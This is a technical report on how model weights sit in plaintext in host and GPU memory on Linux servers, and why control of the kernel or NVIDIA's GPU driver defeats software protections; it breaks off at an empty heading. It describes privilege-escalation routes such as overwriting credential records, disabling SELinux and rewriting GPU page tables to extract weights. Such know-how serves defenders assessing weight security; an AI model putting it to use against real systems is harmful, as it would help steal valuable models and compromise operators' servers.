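# GPU Drivers, Kernel Exploits and the Limits of Software Memory Protection

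## How the operating system and the GPU driver control memory

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Such models usually run on Linux servers with GPUs, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. In practice a GPU cannot compute with encrypted weights, so every machine that trains or serves the model holds them unencrypted in memory. The kernel and the GPU driver keep other programs on that machine from accessing them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs with full processor privilege and decides which program may use which memory. The GPU driver is code inside the kernel that manages the GPU, its memory and its communication with programs.

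The weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run the model. Security engineers often say that the kernel's limits on memory last only until an intruder takes over the kernel. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of where the limits come from.

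### User mode, kernel mode and page tables

Control of memory starts in the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor. At any moment, the CPU runs in either user mode, which blocks some operations, or kernel mode, which allows all of them. Ordinary programs run in user mode, and the kernel runs in kernel mode. According to a Linux driver textbook from Packt, most device drivers also run in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to memory and the machine's devices.

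A program that needs something from the kernel, such as the contents of a file, makes a system call. The processor switches to kernel mode, enters the kernel at a point the kernel set in advance, runs the kernel's code for that request and switches back. According to the reference site LINFO, every process (a running program) begins in user mode and leaves it only to obtain a kernel service. The process specifies the request and its arguments, but the kernel determines which code then runs.

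A user-mode program never handles physical addresses, the real locations in the memory chips. It uses virtual addresses, which a part of the processor called the memory management unit translates using page tables. These tables divide memory into pages, typically of 4 KB, and each entry holds the physical location of one page along with permission bits, such as whether the program may write to it. Every process has its own set of tables. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* describes what happens when a translation fails. The memory management unit raises a page fault, the processor pauses the program, and a kernel function takes over. If the page is only missing from memory, the kernel fetches it. If the program had no right to the address, the kernel sends the program a signal that usually terminates it.

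When one process holds model weights in memory, other processes are kept from reading the weights only because they have no virtual address that maps to those pages. The weights themselves are not encrypted.

The page tables are data in main memory, and the kernel writes them. The kernel can also reach much more memory than any process can. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Management*, on 64-bit x86 processors the kernel has one region of virtual memory that all processes share, and part of it maps all physical memory directly. This direct mapping spans 64 TB of address space with four levels of page tables and 32 PB with five. Kernel code can turn a physical address into a virtual address it can use by adding an offset, so a page of weights that belongs to a single process normally has a kernel address as well.

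A kernel module is code, often a device driver, that the kernel loads while running. According to course notes from Dartmouth, the kernel allocates pages in its own space, copies the module's code there and links it with the rest of the kernel. The programming guide *Modules vs Programs* notes that even the smallest module links against the entire kernel. All of this code runs in the same kernel mode, and the standard page tables do not separate a module from the kernel's own memory manager. A driver loaded this way, whether for a webcam or a GPU, therefore has as much power over the machine's memory as any other part of the kernel.

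A process running as root, the Linux administrator account, still runs in user mode and must request privileged operations from the kernel. The kernel grants almost all of these requests, usually including requests to load a new module.

### From encrypted storage to GPU memory

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) at one byte each occupies 1 TB, or 125 GB per GPU if eight GPUs share it evenly. Real models are about this size. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for loading weights quickly, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that are stored in a more compact format and take up 805 GB on disk.

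A file may be encrypted on disk, in which case the kernel needs the key before any program can use the file. The kernel then decrypts whatever a permitted program reads. Linux can encrypt individual files, using fscrypt, or a whole storage volume. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, once the key is in place only "the correctness of the kernel" keeps the contents confidential on the running system. Other users of the machine are restricted by ordinary file permissions, not by encryption. Anyone with root, or with the ability to run code in the kernel, can copy everything that a key in use protects. Special hardware can stop such an intruder from stealing the main keys for later use, but the files remain readable while the machine is on. Removing the key does not clear all decrypted data from memory, because the kernel by default frees decrypted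 pages without wiping them.

The decrypted data goes first to main memory, also called host memory. *UMLoad* (2026) traces the steps on machines whose CPU and GPU share one memory. The serving program maps the weight file into its address space, and as the program accesses the file, the kernel reads the contents into the page cache, the area of memory where it keeps file data. The program then allocates GPU memory and copies the weights into it, either directly from the mapped pages or through staging buffers, which are areas of host memory used only for the transfer. Zhu and colleagues note that standard loaders on servers with separate GPU memory also make staging copies.

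During loading, up to 1 TB of plaintext can be in the page cache, and staging buffers can hold second copies of parts of it. The serving process, root, and the kernel with all its modules can read it, as can any other process with permission to open the decrypted file. The copy in the page cache may stay after loading until the kernel needs the space. Some operators will want to keep it there so that a restart doesn't have to read from disk. Even from main memory, loading with the usual tools is slow. Zhu and colleagues measured 45 to 67 seconds to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto its GPUs this way.

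The data reaches the GPU by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory without the CPU's involvement. It crosses the link between CPU and GPU unencrypted, except in confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host's kernel.

NVIDIA's *Magnum IO GPUDirect Storage* moves data from storage into GPU memory without an intermediate copy in host memory, provided, according to NVIDIA's *Overview Guide*, that the program opens the file in a mode that avoids buffering there. Encryption tends to prevent this direct transfer, because data that the kernel has to decrypt must go to the CPU first. AMD, which has an equivalent for its own GPUs, lists encrypted volumes among the things that force a fallback from the direct path. Weights that the kernel decrypts as it reads them from disk will therefore generally be in plaintext in host memory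 for a while.

A model's weights are in plaintext in GPU memory for as long as the model runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential-computing features, treats it as a fixed requirement that code and data be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory for the GPU to process them. The GPU copy of the weights can be larger than the file. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 217 GB on each of four GPUs, 868 GB in all, partly because every GPU needs its own copy of some weights.

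A server can also copy a loaded model from another server without reading it from disk again. FlashBoot does this by copying weights from one server's GPUs to another's over the rack's internal network. The receiving server imports a 64-byte handle, maps the remote GPU's memory in about 10 milliseconds and copies the data. It can therefore hold a full plaintext copy without ever having had the key to the encrypted file.

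### The layers of NVIDIA's GPU software

Most published work on GPU driver security concerns NVIDIA, whose software runs partly in user mode, partly in the kernel and partly on the GPU itself.

The top layer consists of CUDA, NVIDIA's interface for programming its GPUs, and a closed-source library called the user-space driver. Both run inside the process that uses the GPU and have no more privilege than that process. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, intercepted the commands that this library issues. To start a piece of work, the library writes commands into a buffer, adds an entry pointing to them to a queue, and then writes to a "doorbell", a GPU register mapped into the process's address space. The GPU fetches the commands by DMA and runs them. None of these steps involves a system call.

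The kernel part of the driver does most of its work before the process submits commands. Only it can map the doorbell into the process's memory, and it sets up the queue and the memory that the commands will use. After that it is mostly uninvolved, which helps speed but also means that the driver does not inspect each command. The GPU hardware keeps one GPU program out of another's data by applying the mappings that the driver made beforehand.

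NVIDIA says the kernel part of its driver has five modules. The two that matter most for memory are nvidia.ko, the main module, which operates the hardware, and nvidia-uvm.ko, which provides unified memory. In unified memory, the CPU and GPU use the same virtual addresses, and the driver moves pages to whichever one needs them. When unified memory no longer fits in the GPU's memory, the driver moves the least recently used pages back to main memory. Weights that a program has placed in unified memory can therefore return to main memory as plaintext without the program copying them.

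Processes communicate with these modules mainly through ioctls, system calls that send device-specific commands to a driver. The security company Quarkslab notes that most of the NVIDIA modules' ioctls are open to unprivileged users. NVIDIA intends them for its own libraries, but any program that can open the GPU's device files can issue them directly, and the source code, which NVIDIA has published since 2022, includes the definitions the program would need. NVIDIA still ships a proprietary version of the modules, built on the same underlying code, for some older GPUs, but Blackwell and later generations work only with the open version.

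The next layer is NVIDIA's firmware, which runs on a small controller in the GPU called the GPU System Processor, or GSP. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the CPU, and GPUs from the Turing generation onwards use it by default. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's explanation that the driver's resource manager is now split between the host CPU and the GSP. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel part of the driver, so an ordinary process has no direct channel to it.

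The GPU has its own page tables. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each process using the GPU gets a separate GPU address space. A memory management unit on the GPU translates every access through that process's tables, which are stored in GPU memory. The kernel part of the driver allocates the tables and controls their contents. Each entry contains a physical page address, permission bits and a two-bit field that marks the page as GPU memory or the host's main memory, so the tables also control which host memory a GPU program can access.

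The page tables are small compared with the memory they protect. The driver normally uses 2 MB pages on the GPU, each with a 16-byte entry. A 125 GB share of memory therefore needs about 60,000 entries, which take up a little under 1 MB.

On the CPU side, the driver controls the buffers that the GPU may read and write and the GPU registers that a process may access. For this it relies on the rest of the kernel, which also programs the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may access. On the GPU side, the driver controls memory allocation, page tables, switching between processes and the channel to the GSP. GPUs don't have a hierarchy of privilege levels like a CPU's, so Lin and colleagues define code on a GPU as privileged if it can do what the kernel part of the driver can, such as reading any GPU memory.

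### The assumed attacker

The attacker here already runs code as an ordinary process on a serving or training node, but does not have root, cannot touch the hardware and has no permission to read the weight files. This access can come from a flaw in the serving software, a stolen account or a malicious dependency (a software package that the operator installed without knowing what was in it). RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, including counterparts to all three.

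The kernel's limits on memory help protect the weights only when the attacker controls a process other than the one serving the model, such as a monitoring agent or another user's job. Code inside the serving process can already read the weights, because that process's page tables map them. Running the processes in containers changes little, since containers on a machine normally share one kernel.

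An attacker who already runs a process on the same machine as the target usually tries local privilege escalation, which means going from an ordinary account or process to root or to control of the kernel. The attack surface is all the code that the attacker's process can reach with input it chooses. On any Linux machine, this includes the code that handles the system calls available to the process. On a GPU node, it often includes the GPU driver too, because a process that uses the GPU must be able to open the GPU's device files.

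## Why control of the kernel defeats software limits on memory access

Linux has many ways to stop one process from reading another's data. An administrator can set file permissions, forbid debugging, filter system calls and add a second access policy that binds even root. These look like separate barriers, but they all depend on the kernel, and an attacker who controls the kernel can get past every one of them. The argument has three premises:

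1. Kernel code enforces each restriction, using data in kernel memory.
2. An attacker who controls the kernel can change that code or data, or can reach the protected memory without running the check.
3. Nothing below the kernel checks the access again.

Where all three hold, the restriction no longer limits the attacker. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, applies this reasoning to servers that run models. The two companies argue that a kernel module that isolates processes purely in software is not enough, because another kernel module could disable or bypass it.

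*The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the kernel developers' documentation, matches the first premise. By default, ordinary users cannot read each other's private files or memory, or debug each other's processes. Users without special capabilities (portions of root's power that Linux can grant separately) also cannot alter the kernel's configuration, memory or state. The other guarantees depend on this last one, because the kernel stores the data it uses to enforce them in its own memory. If a bug matters only after an attacker has broken one guarantee, the developers class it as a weakness, not a vulnerability. They therefore promise little about which protections still hold once an attacker controls the kernel.

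The kernel marks its own code and constants as read-only, so an attacker who can write to kernel memory usually cannot overwrite the function that checks permissions. But those marks are stored in page tables, which the kernel writes. Much of the data that the checks use must also stay writable because it changes while the machine runs, so an attacker can change that data instead. An attacker who wants to steal weights from main memory may not need to change anything. The kernel's direct mapping covers all physical memory, so being able to read any kernel address is enough.

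The processor checks every memory access against page tables that the kernel writes. An ordinary server's hardware has no separate record of which process should have which page.

### Testing the argument on six restrictions

The table applies the argument to six common restrictions. The last column shows how much work each one adds for an attacker who has a usable kernel flaw.

| Restriction | What enforces it | What kernel control changes | Added work for the attacker |
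|---|---|---|---|
| File and user permissions | Kernel code that compares a process's credentials with a file's owner and permission bits | The attacker edits the credentials or reads the file's contents from memory | Almost none |
| Limits on debugging (ptrace) | Kernel code that checks accounts, capabilities and a system-wide setting | The attacker edits any of these or reads the memory without ptrace | Almost none |
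| System-call filters | A filter that the kernel applies to each system call a process makes | The attacker removes the filter or acts from inside the kernel, where it does not apply | Possibly a lot before the compromise, little afterwards |
| Mandatory access control | Kernel code that looks up labels in a policy | The attacker turns enforcement off or changes a label | Often one more change to kernel memory |
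| Lockdown with signed modules | Kernel code that refuses certain requests, even from root | The attacker already has the access that lockdown denies to root | None with kernel control, a further flaw with root alone |
| Pages removed from the kernel's memory map | Kernel page tables that have no entry for those pages | The attacker restores the entries or goes through a privileged process | Some, and more than for the other five |

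According to Howells, in *Credentials in Linux*, every process points to a credential record that contains its user and group numbers and its capabilities, and links to its security label. When the process tries to open a file, the kernel checks this record, the file's own security attributes and the requested action against its rules to decide whether to allow the action.

Root's user number is zero. The kernel does not recheck the password or how the process started, so when it checks file permissions, it treats any process whose record has zero in the right field as root. Lin and colleagues obtained a single four-byte write to a kernel address of their choice, used it to set a process's effective user number to zero, and got a root shell. An attacker can instead change which record the process points to. *Harvest Season for SLUB* (2026), a study of Linux kernel exploitation, gets root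 by redirecting this pointer to a fully privileged record that the kernel already holds.

Howells describes credential records as immutable once they are in use. Kernel code that needs to change one must copy it, alter the copy and switch the process to the copy. The compiler catches accidental violations of this programming rule in the source code, but it cannot stop a write that an attacker causes while the kernel is running.

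Ptrace is the system call that debuggers use to read and change another process's memory. The Linux kernel documentation describes four levels of restriction on it. At the loosest, a process may attach to most others that run under the same account. At that level, an attacker who controls a monitoring agent running under the same account as the serving process could read the weights without any kernel flaw. The next level normally limits a process to debugging its own descendants, the third requires a special capability, and the strictest stops all attaching. These settings help against ordinary processes, and the strictest also applies to root. An attacker in the kernel can ignore them, because the direct mapping gives access to the same pages.

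System-call filters are mostly useful before an attacker controls the kernel. Linux's seccomp lets a program give up system calls it does not need. *Kernel Self-Protection*, in the Linux kernel documentation, presents this as a way to reduce the kernel code that a process can reach, which may make a particular bug unreachable. A filter on a process that uses the GPU still has to allow the ioctls that the GPU driver needs. The kernel stores the filter separately from the credential record, so a process that becomes root through an altered record is still filtered. The attacker then has to remove the filter with another write or work through a different process.

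Mandatory access control adds a policy that applies to every process, including those running as root. SELinux, a widely used example, labels each process and file and allows access only if a rule permits it for that pair of labels. A process with root's user number but a restricted label may therefore still be unable to open the weight file. Garrett (2017), in *Why lock down the kernel?*, listed such policies, along with audit rules and signature checks, among the measures that depend on a trustworthy kernel. *Aftershock* (2026), which analyses 17 working exploits against Android's Linux kernel, describes one in which the flaw let the attacker only subtract one from a number in kernel memory. Using it once was enough to turn off SELinux enforcement, and a second use gave the process every capability.

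Removing pages from the kernel's memory map slows an attacker. A program can request such pages with the system call memfd_secret. The kernel then removes its own mapping of them, so only processes with the right file descriptor can reach them. An attacker whose exploit can only read memory through the kernel's direct mapping cannot read these pages. According to the Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)*, an attacker in the kernel would have to create new page-table entries or start a privileged process that extracts the data with ptrace. The manual page says this makes the data much harder to extract, but gives "no 100% guarantee".

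This protection works better for a cryptographic key than for a terabyte of weights. The kernel cannot read a file directly into these pages, and the function that drivers commonly use to prepare a program's memory for DMA does not work on them. So a serving program would generally have to move the weights through ordinary buffers, both when loading them into the protected pages and when sending them to the GPU. The protection also would not cover the copy in GPU memory.

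### Root and kernel control

Lockdown, the remaining row in the table, exists because root is separate from the kernel. Matthew Garrett, who worked on lockdown for seven years, describes root as "a privileged user, but nevertheless a user". Root's processes still run in user mode, outside the kernel.

For most of Linux's history this boundary was easy to cross. Root could load its own module or write to physical memory through a special device file. Requiring modules to be signed did not secure the boundary. *Linux kernel lockdown and UEFI Secure Boot* (mjg59, 2018) points out that before lockdown, root could get around the requirement with kexec, a feature that starts a new kernel from the running one.

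Lockdown, added to Linux in version 5.4, closes these routes together. According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it forbids or restricts direct access to kernel memory, several ways of configuring devices, and modules without a valid signature, among other things. On a locked-down machine, an attacker with root needs another flaw to take over the kernel. That flaw can be in a properly signed module, since a signature only shows who approved the code, not whether it is sound.

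Root is well placed to find such a flaw because, as *Kernel Self-Protection* notes, it has a "vastly increased attack surface" compared with an ordinary user. The kernel's threat model also does not count anything the machine's root user does as a vulnerability. The developers still want reports of such problems, but they handle them as ordinary bugs. The kernel project therefore does not fully treat lockdown as a security boundary, even though an operator may rely on it as one.

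Lockdown may also be off. According to the manual page, it turns on automatically on x86 and Arm machines that start in Secure Boot mode, in which the firmware checks the software it starts. But according to NVD's *CVE-2025-1272 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Fedora's kernels from version 6.12 had lockdown disabled without any warning, so root could load unsigned modules.

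For an attacker who only wants the weights, the difference between root and kernel control often doesn't matter. David Howells (2018), who also worked on lockdown, explained in the mailing-list discussion *Kernel lockdown for secure boot* that lockdown is meant to keep keys stored in the kernel from being read, but that an attacker can still take a key held in an ordinary process. Model weights are also held in an ordinary process. Lockdown doesn't stop an attacker with root from opening the decrypted weight file or attaching a debugger to the serving program, though another policy might.

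Lockdown has a stricter "confidentiality" mode, which tries to stop root from reading kernel memory as well as changing it. The kernel has no good way to mark which parts of its memory contain secrets, so this mode blocks access to all of it, which breaks many tools for tracing problems. Garrett advised general-purpose Linux distributions to use only the weaker "integrity" mode. Neither mode is meant to protect the memory of ordinary processes from root.

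Control of the kernel gives an attacker more power than root does if the operator has restricted root, for example with SELinux or the strictest ptrace setting. It also lets the attacker falsify what the machine reports about itself. Root inside a container can be much weaker than root on the host. Linux can let ordinary users create a user namespace, where they hold every capability but still cannot load kernel modules or mount disks.

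### Weights in GPU memory

On servers with separate GPU memory, the kernel's direct mapping covers main memory but not the GPU's. An attacker who can run code in the kernel can still read the weights in GPU memory, because the GPU driver is part of the kernel and can map any of that memory. The attacker can use the driver's functions or operate the GPU's registers directly to change the GPU's page tables, giving their own GPU program access to the serving process's memory. Outside its confidential-computing mode, the GPU has no record of who owns the data other than these page tables.

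A kernel flaw that allows only writes to main memory is less useful to an attacker, because the GPU's page tables are normally in GPU memory. The simplest next step is often to become root and reach the weights through the serving process, which already has access to them on the GPU. The attacker could also tamper with the driver's own records, but this requires knowledge of how the driver works, much of which is available from NVIDIA's published source code.

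Lin and colleagues showed that a process that controls the GPU's page tables can read and write all 48 GB of a card's memory. Their attack started outside the kernel. It used Rowhammer, a technique that causes errors in memory chips by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly, to corrupt entries in the attacker's own GPU page tables. The attacker's process then extracted weights from a language model that another process was serving. It read 2 MB in 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds. At that rate, copying a 125 GB share of a model would take about 6 to 19 seconds.

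The experiment used an RTX A6000 workstation card with error correction turned off, which limits where that particular attack would work. But the consequences of controlling the page tables are the same however that control is gained, and the kernel part of the driver has it from the start.

The kernel developers' guarantees do not cover NVIDIA's driver. Their threat model excludes modules from outside the official kernel source, and they refer reports about such modules to the vendor. But the processor runs these modules with the same privileges as the rest of the kernel, so a flaw in NVIDIA's module can undo the protections that the developers do guarantee.

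### Where the argument does not apply

Not every kernel flaw gives an attacker control of the kernel. Some only crash the machine, which interrupts the service but reveals no weights. Others leak a few bytes that the attacker cannot choose. The threat model does not count these small leaks, or even leaks of kernel addresses, as vulnerabilities, though addresses can help an attacker exploit a different flaw. *Kernel Self-Protection* takes as its worst case an attacker who can read and write all kernel memory, and notes that many bugs give less access.

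Still, a flaw that limits what an attacker can write may be enough for a working exploit. Of the 17 exploits in *Aftershock*, ten could write any value to any address. Four could choose the address but not freely choose the value, and three could choose the value but write only to certain addresses. Such limits are therefore not a dependable defence, leaving aside the kernel's specific defences against memory corruption. Because the sample includes only exploits that worked, it doesn't show how many limited flaws are unexploitable.

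The third premise fails when something below the kernel enforces the limit. A hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines and controls the memory each one can access) can keep a compromised kernel in one virtual machine from reaching the memory of another. Confidential virtual machines also protect their memory from the host's kernel. But if the serving program and the attacker share a virtual machine, their separation still depends on that machine's kernel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that placing a whole virtual machine inside the protected boundary adds the operating system and its services to what an attacker can target.

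An attacker who controls the kernel also cannot read data that never reaches the machine. If a model is spread over several servers, a compromised kernel on one of them exposes only the part held there, although the same flaw will often work on the others. An external key service can hold a master key outside the GPU server and decrypt data on request. The attacker might misuse the server's permission to request decryption, but could not copy a key that never leaves the service. This helps protect encrypted copies of the weights stored elsewhere, but not weights the server has already decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of such a service. For the riskiest models, they suggest keeping it offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

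An attacker who controls a server's kernel can remove any limit set on that server, but not a network limit enforced by a separate device that the attacker does not control. Sending out 1 TB takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, and more than nine days if the device limits traffic to 10 megabits per second.

Similarly, an attacker who controls the kernel can erase or forge logs on that machine, but that control doesn't extend to copies another machine has already received. Those copies are most reliable for events before the attacker took control. Traffic records collected by network equipment can remain reliable afterwards.

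An attacker may also not need to compromise the kernel, because code inside the serving process can already read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bugs in how a serving program handles its input, or in libraries such as PyTorch, a common framework for running models, could let an attacker run code in the program or extract its memory. Their warning concerns programs inside hardware-protected environments, where the host's kernel cannot read the memory. They also describe an attack in which an intruder with a cloud administrator's account finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's access policy and decrypts the weights without running code on a GPU server.

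## How user programs reach flaws in the GPU driver

On a GPU node, an ordinary process can usually reach NVIDIA's kernel driver, which accepts a very large number of commands.

### Device files and the resource manager

On Linux, a program uses a device by opening a special file that represents it. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for a container sandbox that Google develops, lists the files that a CUDA program needs. `/dev/nvidiactl` mostly takes commands that aren't for a particular GPU. Each GPU has its own numbered file, starting with `/dev/nvidia0`, and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` gives access to the unified-memory module.

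The program sends ioctls to these files, but the ioctls rarely carry the program's data. Instead, the program asks the driver to prepare a mapping of GPU memory, has the kernel add that mapping to its address space, and then reads and writes the memory directly.

In 2023 gVisor's developers recorded a minimal CUDA program sending 14 different ioctls to the main module. The program can reach far more code than that number suggests. The main module handles a few ioctls itself and passes most of them to the resource manager, the part of the driver that keeps track of GPU memory and other resources as objects. One of the 14 ioctls creates objects. The program specifies the class of object, and the code for that class interprets the rest of the request. Another ioctl carries control commands, and the design document calls it "essentially another level of ioctls". Each class and command has its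 own parameters, so the driver's programmers had to write the checks for each one separately.

The gVisor sandbox recognised 183 of the driver's control commands in April 2026, according to a change to its *nvproxy* component that an outside contributor, ibondarenko1, proposed that month. The driver accepts more, because gVisor covers only the commands that common GPU computing needs and some of the others are undocumented. A driver can have a great deal of code behind such an interface. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) reports more than three million lines for one unnamed Linux GPU driver and attributes many of the flaws in such drivers to their size and complexity.

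The resource manager also separates programs from each other. By default, a program that has opened the control file cannot use objects that another program created through its own open copy of the file. The code for this check is in the same module as all the command handlers, so an error in any handler may let a program bypass the check.

Two of the driver's jobs require especially careful tracking of exactly when each piece of memory is still in use. The first is letting the GPU use a range of a program's ordinary memory. The driver finds the physical pages and pins them, which stops the kernel from moving or reusing them until the program releases the object. The second is moving pages of unified memory between main memory and the GPU. A tracking mistake in either job can cause a use-after-free, in which code keeps using memory that the kernel has already freed and perhaps reallocated.

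### Why GPU containers need access to the driver

A container limits what a group of processes can see of the machine, but it shares the host's kernel, so its processes must open the host driver's device files to use the GPU. On NVIDIA systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually makes these files available. According to the security company Wiz, the toolkit mounts the GPU devices and NVIDIA's libraries and tools into the container before the container's own program starts. The libraries come from the host because NVIDIA requires the user-mode and kernel parts of its driver to have matching versions.

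Attackers can also target the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Wiz found a flaw in it, CVE-2024-0132, that let a malicious container image escape to the host without exploiting a flaw in the driver.

Operators can't leave `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, the device file for unified memory, out of a GPU container. gVisor's developers list it among the files that GPU containers are known to require, although they found that performance-sensitive programs mostly copy data to the GPU explicitly and make little use of unified memory. PyTorch's code used unified memory only once outside tests. The developers also could not replace the file with a buffer of their own, because the GPU itself triggers some of the page movements and the sandbox cannot intercept them.

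NVIDIA's own sandbox for AI agents, OpenShell, has the same limitation. NVIDIA (2026) advertises that giving an agent access to the GPU does not relax "any other isolation layer". The agent still runs under an unprivileged account and can open only the files its policy allows. But the host's kernel enforces both limits, and an agent with GPU access can send commands to a driver inside that kernel.

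### Which parts of the driver are open

NVIDIA open-sourced its driver's kernel modules in 2022, but the GSP firmware and the user-space libraries, including CUDA, remain closed. Google's operating system for container hosts had switched to the open modules by mid-2023, and Quarkslab notes that NVIDIA has recommended them for both consumer and server hardware since 2024. People often describe the driver as proprietary, and *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon*, by the container-security company Edera, complains that the whole stack is closed-source, including the code that runs in kernel mode. This is out of date for the kernel modules.

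A process can bypass the closed libraries, so they do little to protect or endanger the kernel. The closed firmware, which runs on the GSP, matters more because the driver passes some requests to it. Outside auditors can read the code that forwards these requests but not the code that acts on them.

Publishing the modules helps auditors and attackers in much the same way. Metzger and colleagues consider independent audits of closed drivers infeasible. With the open modules, Quarkslab's researchers could use NVIDIA's header files to build ioctls directly, trace a crash to the responsible line and later examine NVIDIA's fix. Attackers can do the same, and they can also compare the source before and after a security update to learn what it fixed, then look for machines that have not installed it. They could also make this comparison with compiled modules, but it would take longer. Openness therefore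 helps defenders most when someone audits the code and operators install updates quickly.

AMD's Linux driver is part of the official kernel source. The kernel's maintainers review changes to it, distributions deliver its fixes with their kernel updates, and the kernel developers' threat model covers it, unlike NVIDIA's modules. Metzger and colleagues explain that Linux GPU drivers like AMD's use a shared graphics subsystem for common tasks, with the vendor's code beneath it for the particular device. More people examine the shared part, but the vendor's part is still large and specialised. AMD's GPUs also depend on closed firmware. A flaw in the driver can do the same damage as it could if the driver were outside the official source.

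### NVIDIA's security bulletins for 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in batches. In 2023 gVisor's developers said these came every three to four months, and recent bulletins have appeared at roughly that pace.

Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver* (2025) lists six flaws in the Linux driver for October 2025. The January 2026 bulletin has five entries, as indexed in Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 flaws for May 2026. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), the bulletin of 30 September 2026 disclosed 98 flaws in the GPU driver, 63 of high and 35 of medium severity, plus others in vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines.

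| Bulletin | Flaws | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | Linux driver only |
| January 2026 | 5 | Windows and Linux together |
| May 2026 | 15 | Windows and Linux together |
| September 2026 | 114 | 98 in the Windows and Linux drivers and firmware, 16 in vGPU |

These counts do not give a yearly rate for the Linux kernel modules, because many entries apply to both Windows and Linux and the September total also includes firmware. A bulletin counts the flaws that someone found and NVIDIA fixed, so a more thorough search produces a higher count from the same code. The jump in September therefore does not mean that the driver became less safe during 2026, but it does show that a great many flaws were still in the driver after years of regular fixes.

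HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) identifies the most severe of the September flaws as CVE-2026-47574. The flaw has a score of 9.9 out of 10 and affects the Linux vGPU manager, so it matters more to operators who divide GPUs among virtual machines than to those who run a model directly on the host. A later bulletin, from 24 November 2026, concerns NVIDIA's embedded Jetson and IGX boards. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) lists ten flaws in that bulletin, none in the server GPU driver.

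Three flaws from May 2026 show what the entries contain. CVE-2026-24187 is a use-after-free in the Linux driver that could allow an attacker to run code and gain privileges. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports its score as 8.8, the highest in that bulletin. CVE-2026-24190 is in the kernel part of the Windows and Linux drivers and, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-24190*, could give a user "improper access to GPU resources". An advisory from the UAE's Cyber Security Council, which the financial centre ADGM distributed, scores it at 7.8. CVE-2026-24194 affects only Linux and is a permissions mistake in one of the kernel part's handlers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24194* (2026) also scores it at 7.8. According to stack.watch's *Privilege Escalation via Improper Permission in NVIDIA Display Driver (Linux)* (2026), the attack is not complex and requires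 local access and few privileges.

CVE-2026-24190 and CVE-2026-24194 appear to be permission errors rather than memory corruption. An attacker exploits such an error by making a request that the driver should refuse but instead grants. Kernel defences that look for corrupted memory don't detect this because no memory is corrupted.

Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 flaws from May as low severity, even though NVIDIA's own scores put most of them in the high range. This is probably because each flaw requires local access, which makes it far less urgent for a company worried about attacks over the internet. An attacker who already runs a process on a GPU node has that access, so the low rating can mislead there. Some flaws require more than local access. For example, NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail* says that this timing flaw in the Linux driver could leak sensitive memory, but Cybersecurity Help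 lists it as needing a privileged account.

### Whether attackers have used these flaws

There is no public sign that anyone has used a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver in a real attack. The tracking site vuln.today counted 94 CVEs in NVIDIA products up to July 2026. Two had a public demonstration of an attack, and none was in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. When NVIDIA released its October 2025 fixes, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* found no reports of attacks. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24193 (GCVE-0-2026-24193)* (2026) reproduces an entry in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of that flaw, which dates from May 2026 and lets an attacker write outside the bounds of memory.

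This evidence is weak because a catalogue can list only the attacks that someone has noticed, and an intruder who took over a GPU node through its driver could erase the local logs. The vuln.today count also predates the September bulletin.

Attackers exploit flaws in GPU drivers on phones. Metzger and colleagues cite Google's finding that attackers used nine zero-days recorded in 2023 to gain privileges on Android, and that four of these were in GPU drivers. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the maintainers have fixed it. An app on a phone runs in a tight sandbox, but it has to draw on the screen, so the sandbox lets it send commands to the GPU driver. The driver is therefore one of the few large pieces of kernel code that a malicious app can reach.

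A GPU container on a server is in a very similar position, although the drivers are different. A single exploit for a popular phone's GPU may work on millions of devices, which makes it worth a spyware company's investment. NVIDIA's server driver runs on far fewer machines, but some of them hold very valuable model weights. The record of phone exploits shows that skilled attackers can find and use flaws in this kind of code, but it provides little evidence of how often they have tried on servers.

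### The Quarkslab exploit

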